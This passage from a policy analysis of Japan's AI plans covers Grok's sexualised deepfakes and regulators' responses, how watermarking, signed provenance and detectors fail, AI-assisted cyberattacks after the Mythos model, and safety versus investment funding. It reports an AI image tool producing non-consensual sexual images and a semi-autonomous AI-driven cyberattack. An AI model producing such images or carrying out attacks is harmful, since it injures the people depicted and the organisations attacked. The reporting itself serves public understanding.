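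That is a large improvement, but it leaves room for a lot of abuse. At the earlier pace of roughly 420,000 images a day, 10% would be about 42,000 a day, though not all of them would be non-consensual. AI Forensics also found that Grok's own website and app could produce far more explicit images than the version on X, so a user refused on X could go there instead.

Japan's request probably did not cause the change. The share had already fallen two days before Onoda announced the request, and X was under pressure from several other governments. The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The European Commission followed on 26 January with an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Probed by EU Over Grok's Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).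 Both investigations could lead to large fines.

#### How it ended

By late 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office did not appear to have published X's reply, issued guidance to the company by name, or announced that it was satisfied.

In June 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that X and xAI were still breaking privacy law because users could create such images despite the new safeguards, according to *Grok's sexualized deepfakes violate Canada's privacy law, watchdog rules* (2026). Dufresne put the total at more than 1.8 million sexualised deepfakes in 10 days. This is lower than the estimate of 3 million sexualised images, perhaps because the two counts used different definitions and periods.

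WIRED also found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok months after xAI's promise, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The company removed the ones WIRED found. In November, two US state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies, alleging that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

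A government that relies on requests needs to check whether the company has done enough and tell the public what it found. Canada's commissioner did both, and Japan had at least as much reason to, given how many people there use X.

### How identification technology works and fails

There are three main methods of identifying AI-generated content, and each fails in a different way.

An image generator can add a watermark to the pictures it creates, hiding a pattern that people can't see but a program can detect. Suppose the pattern consists of 100 marks, each either 0 or 1. An unmarked picture would match about 50 by chance. If the program requires at least 80 matches, and the marks are independent, it will wrongly identify an unmarked picture as watermarked less than once in a billion times. A watermarked picture can still pass if cropping or compression destroys up to 20 marks.

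Watermarking works only if the generator adds the pattern. Someone who runs an open model at home can remove the code that adds it, so the 10,000 downloadable programs in the Cabinet Office's study are a serious problem for this method. Someone who uses a commercial service can also try to blur the pattern or run the picture through a second model, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that a picture is real.

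**Signed records of origin.** A camera or AI program can attach a record of how it made a file and sign it with a secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone changes the file without adding a new signed entry, the check fails. A newspaper can use this to prove where its photographs came from.

But a screenshot doesn't keep the record, and some websites remove it when people upload a file. Most genuine pictures have no record either, so a missing one is weak evidence that a picture is fake. Even a valid signature only shows which device or program made the file. Someone could use a camera that signs its files to photograph a fake picture on a screen.

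Developers train detectors on many real and fake examples to find traces of AI in finished pictures, videos or recordings. A detector needs no help from whoever made the file, so it is the only one of the three methods that can work on a forger's unmarked output. However, it may fail on output from a new generator whose traces were not in its training examples, and it sometimes misses fakes or flags real files as fake.

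Those mistakes matter most when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks a million images, 1% of which are fake. The detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine images.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Genuine | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags 59,000 images, and only 16% of them are fake. If the platform deleted them all, it would remove about five genuine images for every fake one.

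If *p* is the share of images that are fake, *s* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine images that it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged images that are fake is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Catching every fake would raise that share only from 16% to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to 91%.

It also helps if the platform checks only pictures that users have reported. If 20% of those are fake, 83% of the pictures that the same detector flags will be fake. A detector is therefore more useful for helping people handle complaints than for automatically filtering everything on the internet.

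All three methods are ways to tell whether AI made something, not whether it is true. An old photograph of a real flood is misinformation if it carries a false date, even though no AI was involved, while an AI-generated illustration in a textbook may be accurate. Ministries that want to reduce false information still need fact-checkers and people who know how to judge a source.

### What the communications ministry has done

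The communications minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, named technology to counter AI-generated false information as one of his ministry's tasks under the plan, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the Headquarters' December meeting. The ministry also commissioned the consulting firm PwC to study technology for countering false information online. PwC delivered the study, *インターネット上の偽・誤情報等への対策技術に係る調査の請負* (PwC, 2026), at the end of March.

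PwC called it urgent to develop, test and introduce such technology. Its examples of the danger include fake videos of politicians that could sway public opinion, invented footage or satellite images of disasters, and fraudulent advertisements that use a celebrity's face. Disasters are a particularly good reason for Japan to act, because people may have only minutes to decide whether a tsunami video is real, and a tool that takes an hour to check it would be of little use.

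It is unclear how much the ministry has spent on building such tools under the plan, or how accurate they are. For the technology to count as a safety measure, the ministry would need to publish the share of fakes that the tools miss and the share of genuine images that they wrongly flag. It would also need to test them on compressed images and on images from generators not used in their training.

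### Are the measures too abstract?

Under the plan, the Cabinet Office is to respond "appropriately" to deepfakes, but the plan sets no deadline, no level of harm that would trigger guidance and no target for helping victims. The law firm Clifford Chance points out in *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) that the accompanying guidelines are no more specific.

Some of the government's advisers shared part of this concern. In April 2026 Naoto Ikegai, a law professor on the Expert Panel, observed that Article 16 relies on companies to provide information voluntarily. Ikegai wanted the government to make its guidance more effective and AISI to have more staff, partly to help with deepfakes. The lawyer Atsushi Okada, another member, favoured using the existing inquiry powers quickly against malicious violations, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. The two proposals are compatible,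 but Okada's could start immediately.

The same month, the Cabinet Office of Japan proposed that AISI provide technical help with inquiries, which would cover deepfakes and include advice on countermeasures. In a case like Grok, AISI could test whether a company's fix works, so officials wouldn't have to rely on the company's claims.

The government's best defence of the plan's lack of detail is that other laws deal with most of the problem. The platform law partly supports this defence. On 24 July 2026, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Recommendations, etc. Concerning Violations of the Publication Obligations Stipulated in Article 28* (2026) named five companies, including Google, Meta and X, that had failed to publish all the required information about how they removed posts. The ministry told them to correct their reports by 31 August or, if that was technically difficult,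 to publish all the required information in the following year's reports. It also demanded progress reports every three months until April 2027.

This was much firmer than the request over Grok because the ministry cited a specific duty, named the companies that had broken it and set dates. Four months earlier, Google and Meta were among five companies that said they complied with the law, according to Jiji Press' *Survey Shows Transparency Gap among Social Media* (2026). The ministry evidently could not rely on voluntary statements of compliance alone.

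However, the violations concerned missing information, not deepfakes as such. The platform law also does little about the closed groups where sexual deepfakes mostly spread, and it regulates the hosting of posts but not the design of image generators. Existing law works best when a victim finds a public post on a large platform and the police can identify the person behind it, and much less well when a stranger makes the image at home and shares it with 20 people.

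Article 16 was supposed to cover such difficult cases, so the objection still has merit. The amendment to the Act that officials outlined in November 2026 may not help either, because it targets high-performance AI that someone could misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism and would probably not cover an ordinary image generator.

### Voices and young people in the second plan

The second plan keeps both measures. The Cabinet Office is to carry out Article 16 inquiries "in a more agile manner", and the entry on identification technology is almost unchanged. The Cabinet Office also acknowledges that possible violations of portrait rights and unauthorised uses of voices attracted public attention in the previous six months.

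The second plan's main addition concerns voices. With a short recording of a voice actor, someone can use AI to make the actor appear to read a new script. Copyright may protect the original recording, but the new one need not copy any part of it. The plan therefore commits the Cabinet Office and seven other bodies to writing guidance on how tort law, the law on compensation for wrongs, applies to such cases. The guidance is to cover the right of publicity, which protects the commercial value of a famous person's identity, and other personality rights, which could also help people who aren't famous.

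They are also to consider whether the law needs to change, including the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. This is more concrete than anything in the first plan on deepfakes, because it identifies a legal gap and a statute that might fill it. But it is only a commitment to examine a change, and even with guidance on tort law, victims still have to find the offender and bring a claim.

The other addition has the Children and Families Agency lead six other bodies, including the police and the justice and education ministries, in taking "necessary measures" so that young people can keep using AI safely. The entry doesn't mention sexual deepfakes, and it describes young people more as users of AI than as victims of other users. But a pupil can be a victim without ever having used an image generator, for example when a classmate misuses their graduation photograph.

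Some work on that problem had begun before the first plan. At the Headquarters' December 2025 meeting, the minister for children's policy, Hitoshi Kikawada, reported that a working group on protecting young people online had listed sexual deepfakes of children among its concerns. Ministries were following a roadmap they had agreed on in September. The second plan gives this work a lead agency within AI policy but sets no date for new measures. The wider consultation services it promises could help victims sooner, if staff know how to get an image removed and when to involve the police.

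## What does the plan do about cyberattack and other crime using AI?

The plan gives AI-assisted cyberattack and fraud only a few lines, which set no date, budget or threshold for action. Most of the government's work on cyberattack followed the announcement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026. By November ministers had adopted two packages of measures and released about ¥10 billion ($63 million) for the second.

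### What the first plan provides

In the introduction to the governance section, the Cabinet Office of Japan describes two "new cybersecurity challenges". One is protecting AI itself from attackers, who may tamper with a model or steal the data it handles. The other is countering attacks that use AI. The government promises "appropriate measures", including "necessary frameworks", but doesn't specify either.

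In one numbered entry, the National Police Agency, with the communications ministry, is to respond to cyberattacks, fraud and other crimes that use AI, and to get better at handling AI-related cyber incidents. In another, the Cabinet Office is to promote AI that improves security in various fields. Three more entries, in the section on using AI, support the use of AI in defence, policing and communications security. The defence ministry, the police and the communications ministry are each responsible for one.

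None of these entries mentions the National Cybersecurity Office, which the government had set up in July 2025, according to a white paper by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The office belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat and later led the response to Mythos.

Fraud has had the least follow-up. Criminals can use AI to write fluent Japanese or imitate a relative's voice on the telephone, and better software security does little to protect someone who is tricked into sending money. The second plan still lists fraud in the police entry but adds no measure specifically against it.

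### Why software flaws became urgent

Nearly all large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider read data or take control. Finding such a flaw has usually taken a specialist a lot of time. The developer then writes a correction, known as a patch, and every organisation that uses the program has to install it. Until it does, anyone who knows about the flaw may be able to exploit it.

In 2026 frontier AI became able to do much of the searching for software flaws. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, noted in its commentary no. 434 that the AI model Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. A software company can use such a model to repair a program before release, but an attacker can use a similar one to look for flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

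Finding flaws faster causes trouble even when defenders find them first. Suppose a hospital's IT staff can test and install 50 patches a month. If AI raises the number of new patches from 40 to 200 a month, the hospital falls 150 further behind every month. Attackers can also learn from a published patch that a flaw exists, so organisations that install patches late could be in more danger than before.

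NIDS also pointed out that sophisticated attacks have required experienced people, which limits how many attacks a group can carry out. If AI does part of these people's work, the same group can attack more targets.

### How Mythos entered Japanese policy

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 105 days after the Cabinet adopted the plan. Large companies in Japan, especially in finance, began to ask what they should do, according to *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる* (坂本, Daiwa Institute of Research, 2026).

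On 12 May Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to take cybersecurity measures as soon as possible because of concern about attacks using Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures* (2026). Six days later ministries adopted a package called Project YATA-Shield. *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* reported that Mythos was again the main reason.

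The government published its draft of the second plan on 19 June. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* treated the decision to revise the plan after six months as a sign of how fast cyber threats were changing. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* also linked the revision to the AI model Mythos. But Takaichi had already asked in December 2025 for a new plan by summer, before the public knew about the model. Mythos therefore helps explain the second plan's content on cyberattack, but not its timing.

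The second plan covers cyberattack in much more detail than the first. It adds an entry that builds on YATA-Shield and lists 12 responsible bodies, led by the Cabinet Secretariat. Another entry commits the government to continuously strengthening its cyber defences with "highly capable frontier AI". Neither entry names Mythos.

Japan also got access to Mythos for cyber defence, apparently around early June. The National Cybersecurity Office had been in contact with the US government and Anthropic since April, according to PulseAugur's *Japan secures access to AI model Mythos for cyber defense*, an automated summary of a Japanese report. Officials planned to work with software vendors while using the model. It is unclear how many people in the government can use it or what they have found.

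### Project YATA-Shield

The "YATA" in Project YATA-Shield stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI". It also refers to the *Yata no Kagami*, a sacred mirror, because officials want an accurate picture of the threat. A set of slides from Japan's health ministry, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, lists nine measures in two groups.

Five of the nine measures are about finding and repairing flaws: closer cooperation with foreign governments and large technology companies, alerts to software vendors, technical support from AISI and others, research, and stronger cyber defence using high-performance AI. AISI's part includes evaluating the cyber abilities of AI models. The other four are alerts to operators of critical infrastructure, early work in finance for other sectors to follow, training, and action on the government's own systems. None of the nine deals with fraud.

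On 18 May officials made these requests:

- Infrastructure operators should put senior managers in charge and treat security as a necessary investment. They should know what equipment they have, install patches promptly and prepare to recover from an attack.
- Government bodies should take similar precautions, and the National Cybersecurity Office would check on them through audits.
- Software vendors should use high-performance AI to reduce flaws before release, and supply patches quickly when they find more.

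Nine government bodies, including the police, the Financial Services Agency and the defence ministry, issued the alert to operators, *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026). In the alert, which is worded as a request, they warned that AI could make attacks faster and larger, advised operators to assume that attackers would misuse it, and encouraged operators to use advanced AI in their own defence.

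Most of this is ordinary good practice. 坂本 concluded in May that companies needed to change their thinking and move faster, but that the essential precautions had not changed. No decisive remedy existed yet. An alert may be enough for a large bank with its own security team, but it does little for a small organisation with nobody to install the patches.

#### Finance first

On 22 May the Financial Services Agency and the Bank of Japan asked financial institutions to prepare for a surge in newly discovered software flaws and the patches for them. They asked institutions to check and strengthen their patching, monitoring and ability to keep working during an attack. They described these as emergency steps and said that institutions would later need to automate some of the work, according to Frontier Advisory & Consulting (2026), a consultancy that sells help with such preparations.

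Finance is a sensible place to start because banks already have a specialised regulator, and a failure at one can disrupt payments at others. The second plan commits the government to extending the work to other fields but doesn't specify which should come next.

According to Japan.co.jp (2026), SoftBank and OpenAI announced a commercial service on 16 June called "Patching as a Service", which finds flaws in the systems of Japanese infrastructure companies and helps to repair them. It could help operators that lack specialists, if they can afford it.

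#### Standards and government systems

On 31 July the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, a separate body that the Prime Minister also leads, adopted unified security standards for critical infrastructure. The lawyers 清水 and 石川 (2026) report in *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定* that it also incorporated YATA-Shield into the document *Cybersecurity 2026*.

The second plan also commits the government to using frontier AI to check its critical systems for flaws. Like the first plan's cyber entries, this commitment has no date or budget. The government set both in November, after a wave of attacks.

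### The November 2026 package

By early November, attackers had gained access to the systems of dozens of Japanese companies and government agencies, and customers' data had leaked, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026). One of the systems was the Government Solution Service, which ministries share for office work. Flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, also caused alarm.

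Takaichi ordered an emergency package on 26 October, and ministers finalized it on 6 November. The Cabinet Secretariat published it as *サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ*. Its four parts cover taking basic precautions (some of which use AI), gathering and analyzing information, responding to attacks, and helping victims.

#### What the ¥10 billion pays for

The ¥10 billion that news reports gave as the size of this package is only the sum that the Cabinet released from its reserve funds that morning for immediate needs. The exact figure is ¥9,959,133,000, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府、サイバー対策に予備費約100億円* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office of Japan recorded that Takaichi told the finance minister and others at the ministers' meeting that evening to keep working on funding for the whole package.

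The table uses the finance ministry's breakdown, which the engineer Jxck (2026) quotes in *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身*.

| Purpose | Amount | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Police equipment for cybersecurity | ¥4.1 billion | Decided |
| Security of the Digital Agency's systems | ¥3.8 billion | Decided |
| AI checks for flaws in important systems of government and related bodies | ¥2.0 billion | Decided |
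| Further funding for the package | No figure | Under discussion |

In its request for the emergency money, the Digital Agency earmarked ¥3.45 billion of its share for the Government Solution Service, which attackers had already entered. That one system would receive about a third of all the emergency money.

The ¥2 billion funds the kind of check the second plan promised in July. The government aims to finish checking its own systems and critical infrastructure by March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *高市早苗宣布百亿日元网络安全方案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. The finance ministry's description doesn't mention private infrastructure, so it is unclear who would pay to check it.

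#### New teams

The package also creates several teams, including a "top gun" team that was due to be set up by the end of November at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which hosts AISI. Its experts are to test systems with simulated attacks, train private security companies and give those companies access to AI tools. This could spread scarce skills more widely than having the team do all the testing.

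A rescue team of public and private experts is due to be in place by March 2027 to help organisations after an attack. If an attack threatens national security, the government would send a joint team from the National Cybersecurity Office, the police and the armed forces.

An outreach team started at the National Cybersecurity Office on 27 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *国家サイバー統括室に「アウトリーチ・チーム」発足* (2026). The office uses its analysis of current attacks to choose organisations at risk, then contacts them and checks their defences. This should help organisations that wouldn't know how to act on a written alert. But the team is expected to have only a few dozen members, so it can visit only a small share of these organisations.

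#### Stronger powers

Takaichi also wants the government to learn of attacks sooner. Reports from infrastructure operators should reach the National Cybersecurity Office within hours if possible, and on the same day at the latest. Ministers are to study amending the cyber law, which the Diet passed in May 2025, to improve how the government gathers information on attacks against Japan. They are also to look at ways for the office to detect suspicious traffic to private companies, as it already can for government bodies.

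These powers would go well beyond the requests that the AI plans rely on. They would also raise questions about how much private communication officials could see.

### Did yearly revision work?

In December 2025 officials named cyberattack as a national security risk and promised to adapt quickly. There is a good case that they did, because less than seven months later they replaced the vague wording with a detailed programme. In December they could not have planned for a model that its developer had not yet announced.

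The plan also needed less detail on cyberattacks because Japan had a separate cybersecurity policy with its own law, office and funding. In November 2025 the Cabinet Secretariat proposed ¥42.49 billion for cybersecurity in the supplementary budget, more than four times the emergency money released a year later.

AI-assisted attacks were already happening when officials wrote the plan. NIDS notes that Anthropic had reported one in August 2025, in which people directed the attack. In a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, AI did much of the work semi-autonomously under human supervision. The plan itself calls AI-enabled attacks an emerging challenge. Officials could have set a date for checking government systems, or asked operators to install patches faster, without knowing about Mythos. They did ask operators in May 2026, and most of the advice they gave was standard.

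The dates also suggest that the revision contributed little to the first response. Ministries adopted YATA-Shield 41 days after Anthropic announced Mythos and 57 days before the Cabinet adopted the second plan. The package came from the Prime Minister's order and the existing cyber institutions, and the second plan then gave it the backing of a Cabinet decision. That backing helps when the work involves 12 bodies, but a yearly revision is too slow to be the main response to a threat that can change within weeks.

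Officials therefore saw the risk in December 2025 but did little in the plan to prepare for it. Better preparation for AI might not have prevented the breaches of autumn 2026, however. Jxck observed that many of the attacks involved design mistakes or outdated software, and that not all of them needed AI. Organisations with those weaknesses would have been vulnerable even without Mythos.

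## How do the safety measures weigh against investment and adoption?

The government devoted far more measures and money to investment and adoption than to safety, although the plan's only numerical commitment is to double the staff of AISI, a safety measure. The plan's case for safety is that people will use AI more once they fear it less, but Japanese surveys provide little evidence for this.

### Targets that never reached the adopted plan

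Press reports from early December 2025 described targets that the plan doesn't contain. Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* reported that a draft called for raising the share of people who use AI to 50% at first and eventually to 80%, and for attracting about ¥1 trillion in private investment. Kyodo News' *Japan aims to raise usage of AI to 80% to catch up* (2025) gave the same figures.

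Neither the text that the Headquarters approved on 19 December nor the draft that the Cabinet Office published earlier that month contains any of these numbers, so the journalists may have seen a different version. Asia News Network reported that officials had rejected such targets as premature.

In the Japanese text, the Cabinet Office of Japan wants "most citizens" of every generation to adopt the attitude of trying AI first, which is the closest the first plan comes to a target for use. The English translation mentions all generations but leaves out "most citizens". The second plan is more ambitious and aims for a society in which most people use AI in everyday life, but neither plan defines "most".

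Another ¥1 trillion figure, for state aid, is easily confused with the draft's figure for private investment. Two days after the Headquarters approved the plan, Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1-T.-Yen Aid for Domestic AI Development* (2025) reported that the government intended to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on developing AI in Japan.

Officials had some reason to avoid a target for use. In a survey by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications in January and February 2026, 58.8% of respondents had used generative AI, up from 26.7% a year earlier, according to *生成 AI利用者この 1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大* (2026). The latest survey included teenagers for the first time, but 52.2% of respondents aged 20 and over had also used it. Japan had therefore passed the draft's first target within about two months of the Cabinet's decision, too soon for the plan to have had much effect.

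The result also depends heavily on what a survey counts. The ministry asked members of an online panel aged 15 to 69 whether they had ever used generative AI. Microsoft estimated actual use across the population, and its figure for Japan in the first quarter was 22.5%, as quoted in Cabinet Office slides from July 2026. China's rate was 93.6% in the ministry's survey but 16.4% in Microsoft's estimate. A 50% target would mean little unless officials also chose how to measure use.

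### Benchmarks without numbers

The plan promises "appropriate benchmarks" rather than targets for monitoring progress. This promise was added late. The draft published in early December provided for follow-up by the Headquarters but didn't mention benchmarks.

Experts pressed for more specifics when officials began to revise the plan. One comment in the April summary of the working groups' discussions, published by Japan's Cabinet Office, was that performance indicators are "very important" for turning AI into economic growth. Another suggestion was to estimate how much productivity would rise if every company used AI as well as the best examples do, and then calculate how much investment Japan would need to reach that level.

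The second plan repeats the promise of benchmarks in the same words, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's July draft. The benchmarks could be performance indicators, according to slides from that month, but the slides don't include any. It is unclear whether the Headquarters has set benchmarks since then.

The experts asked for indicators on investment and the economy. Safety would need its own indicators, such as the share of new frontier models that AISI tests before release, or the time officials take to respond to a report of harm. If the government measures only use and investment, a yearly review could show rapid progress while safety work falls behind.

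### The Prime Minister's request for investment targets

A working group on industrial structure met three times in February and March 2026 to discuss the investment targets that Takaichi had asked for on 19 December.

The result is a footnote in the second plan with projections of public and private investment up to fiscal 2040:

- ¥23.1 trillion for "vertical AI", meaning systems built for a particular industry or task, such as bank lending.
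- ¥10.5 trillion for physical AI, especially robots.
- ¥68.0 trillion for the semiconductors at the core of such systems.

Together these total ¥101.6 trillion, about two-thirds of it for chips. The figures come from a joint meeting of two government economic councils on 24 June 2026 and are clear in Japanese but garbled in the English translation.

The Japanese verb, *sōtei*, means to assume or envisage, so these are projections rather than spending commitments. The footnote doesn't separate public money from private or give any milestones before 2040. It also includes a projection that faster AI adoption will add 0.2 percentage points to growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The second plan has no comparable projection for safety spending.

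### How many measures concern safety?

About one in five of the first plan's numbered entries is in the governance section. The share is slightly higher in the second plan.

| Section of Chapter 3 | First plan | Second plan (July draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | 15 | 18 |
| Developing AI | 17 | 26 |
| Governance | 12 | 17 |
| Adapting society | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 63 | 80 |

Without the six entries on international cooperation, governance makes up less than 10% of the entries in the first plan. Adding the entries on procurement, testbeds and civil liability from other sections raises its share to 14%. In the second plan, 10 of the 80 entries are on domestic governance. From the first plan to the second, development gained the most entries, with nine, while governance gained five.

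These counts show what officials chose to list, but not how much work each entry involves or how effective it is, so a plan with fewer safety measures could still do more for safety. One entry in the first plan covers data centres, computing power, electricity and communications networks for the whole country, while another covers taking part in meetings on technical standards. The governance section also includes measures that promote AI, such as using it to improve security.

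### How much money goes to safety?

The difference in funding is much larger. In June 2026 the industry ministry said it would provide ¥387.3 billion for a single project to develop a Japanese foundation model for controlling robots, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026). Noetra, founded by SoftBank and other firms, leads the project and plans to release a first model as early as this fiscal year and an improved one each year after.

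This aid covers only the first year. According to *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026), the government has committed up to ¥1 trillion over five years and will tie later payments to progress in development.

The first year's aid to Noetra's project is about 44 times the ¥8.8 billion that AISI received in its one-off allocation. Even if Japan had matched the UK institute's initial £100 million, or about ¥20 billion, that would have equaled only 5% of the project's first-year aid.

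Equal spending would make no sense, however, because training a large model takes huge numbers of expensive chips, while a safety institute mainly needs skilled people and enough computing power to run tests. Some development spending may also make AI safer, for example if Noetra's engineers teach a robot to stop when someone steps in front of it. The ratio is therefore a better guide to the government's industrial priorities than to whether AISI has enough money.

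The government is paying for much of the project, so it could make later payments depend on independent safety tests as well as technical progress. Neither news report mentions such a condition.

The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology is supporting Noetra and also receives part of AISI's allocation to study the safety of robots. Its researchers may be able to correct problems early because they know the model well. But someone else should also test the model, since the institute will have helped build it.

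### Which commitments are firmest?

Most entries in the plan set no date, whether they concern safety or growth. Three of the more specific commitments do call for speed.

| Commitment | Timing in the plan | Later progress |
|---|---|---|
| Give staff at ministries' headquarters access to generative AI | "Promptly" | The government's platform covered 180,000 employees by July 2026 |
| Submit a bill to ease the privacy law's consent rules for some AI development | "Early" | The Diet has passed the amendment |
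| Double AISI's staff | "Immediately" | The Cabinet Office still described this as planned in July 2026 |

The safety commitment is the firmest on paper, with both a numerical target and the most urgent timing. But the government moved faster on the two commitments that promote AI use and development, partly because hiring specialists is harder than giving existing staff access to an office tool. The delay also shows that a firm commitment achieves little unless officials prepare the posts and pay it requires.

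The plan also uses different methods to promote investment and safety. The Cabinet Office of Japan lists tax measures, policies for small businesses and an economic security law as ways to attract investment. Small and medium-sized companies can also get subsidies for introducing AI. For safety, companies get guidelines and encouragement, with no penalty if they do nothing. A small company could therefore get public money to install an AI system without showing that anyone had tested it, unless the subsidy has its own conditions.

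### Does less risk lead to more use?

In its survey, the communications ministry asked people who had never used text-generating AI why they hadn't, and allowed them to give more than one reason. Their answers allow a partial test of the plan's argument.

| Reason | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No need for it in daily life or work | 42.4% | 47.7% | 50.9% | 24.7% |
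| Don't know how to use it | 38.8% | 18.5% | 16.5% | 32.9% |
| No attractive service | 12.9% | 10.6% | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| Worried about leaks, security or safety | 10.4% | 19.9% | 16.0% | 20.5% |
| Worried about quality | 6.5% | 13.4% | 14.2% | 26.0% |

In Japan, worries about safety are the fourth most common reason for not using AI, well behind seeing no need for it and not knowing how to use it. These worries are also less common among non-users in Japan than among those in the other three countries, where more people use AI. China's figures are imprecise because only about 70 of its respondents had never used text AI.

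Removing these safety worries could raise AI use only slightly. Of the 45% of respondents in Japan who had never used text AI, 10.4% mentioned safety. If all of them started using it, total use would rise by 4.7 percentage points. Use had risen by 31 points in the previous year, from 24% to 55%, although part of that increase came from adding teenagers to the survey.

The Cabinet Office drew a similar conclusion from the previous year's survey in its July slides. It said that to increase use, Japan has to help people understand why they might need AI and teach them to use it well. The first plan partly reflects this view, since its section on adoption attributes slow uptake to people's poor understanding of AI's effects and risks.

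#### Evidence that worry doesn't prevent use

People can worry about AI and still use it. In the ministry's survey, AI use in Japan had more than doubled from a year earlier, but respondents were also more likely to see a risk in every item that both years' surveys covered. About 75% saw a risk that people would mistake realistic fakes for genuine images or recordings.

Part of this increase reflects fewer "don't know" answers, which fell from 20–22% to 10–13%, depending on the risk. The communications ministry considers it important to keep raising awareness of the risks as use grows. Raising awareness is hard to reconcile with a policy of dispelling anxiety, because people who learn more about fakes may worry about them more.

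A February 2026 survey of 1,442 users for the government's Consumer Commission also found worry alongside regular use. About 60% worried about false information, and similar shares worried about privacy and about losing the ability to think for themselves. *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成 AI調査* (2026) reported that 70% still used generative AI at least once a week and 57% said it had improved their lives. The Cabinet Office of Japan reported that more than half trusted it. Everyone surveyed already used AI, so the survey didn't measure how many others stayed away out of fear.

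#### Evidence in the plan's favour

Worry about safety may be becoming a bigger obstacle. The share of non-users in Japan who gave it as a reason for not using AI rose from 3.7% in the previous year's survey to 10.4%. Worried non-users also grew as a share of all respondents, from about 3% to about 5%, so the rise isn't just a result of less worried people becoming users. The two surveys covered different age groups and may have worded the question differently, so the trend is uncertain.

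Between 16% and 28% of respondents in Japan, depending on the purpose, said they would consider using AI under certain conditions. Those conditions could include safety, but also price or convenience. The ministry suggests that use could grow if more people knew about the benefits of AI and practical examples of its use with well-managed risks.

The plan's argument is more convincing for companies. Leaks of internal information were their most common concern, at 46.4%, followed by inaccurate output at 35.3%, according to the communications ministry. A bank that can't control where its customers' data goes has a good reason to keep AI away from that data. Even so, the share of companies using generative AI for at least one task rose from 55.2% to 86.4% in a year.

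Companies abroad use AI more than Japanese companies do and check it more carefully. Only 26.1% of Japanese companies had experts review AI products and services before introducing them, compared with 52.5% in the United States and 59% in China. The ministry suggests that wider use leads to more checks, rather than the other way around, because companies abroad more often put AI into products for customers and so have more reason to set up reviews.

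#### Why the argument matters for safety

In the working group's discussions on AISI, one expert cautioned officials about presenting the task as dispelling anxiety. Anxiety and risk can change separately. An advertising campaign could reassure people without making any model safer, and an honest report on a dangerous model could worry them more while helping them protect themselves.

Justifying safety measures as a way to increase AI use also means giving priority to the risks that users notice. Someone may give up a chatbot after it leaks their address, but few people would stop using one because it could help a stranger make a pathogen. If the government valued safety only as a way to increase use, it would have little reason to test for such dangers, and less reason to spend money on safety now that use is rising quickly anyway. Preventing serious harm is a better justification, and it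 doesn't depend on survey results on adoption.

### Who thinks the balance is wrong?

The government and the Liberal Democratic Party see safety as a condition of growth. The party says in the summary of its white paper that Japan's fortunes depend on how quickly, widely and safely the country can reorganise itself around AI. In the full paper, it calls for a shift from debating how strict regulation should be to "designing trust".

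This view is strongest where the buyer would suffer from a failure. A hospital has good reason to choose a reliable care robot, so a manufacturer that can prove its robots are safe may sell more of them. The view is weaker where other people bear the harm, since a customer who wants a powerful model for writing software may not pay extra for safeguards that protect a power company from hackers.

Others, such as the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association, think the government has put growth ahead of safety. Kyodo News also reported that unnamed critics found the draft's measures against misuse too vague. The distribution of entries and money and the slow growth of AISI are consistent with a priority on growth. But the government made its only numerical promise about AISI, and it later spent much more on cyber defence and began work on binding rules.

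There is also pressure for faster investment and adoption. Takaichi's request for investment targets and the experts' calls for indicators both implied that the first plan was too vague about growth. The case for faster adoption is serious because Japan is short of workers. The Cabinet Office's July slides cite an estimate by the research firm Mizuho Research & Technologies that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working time by an average of 17.2%, equivalent to about 12 million workers. Delaying adoption also puts people at risk if AI can help staff nursing homes or inspect ageing bridges.

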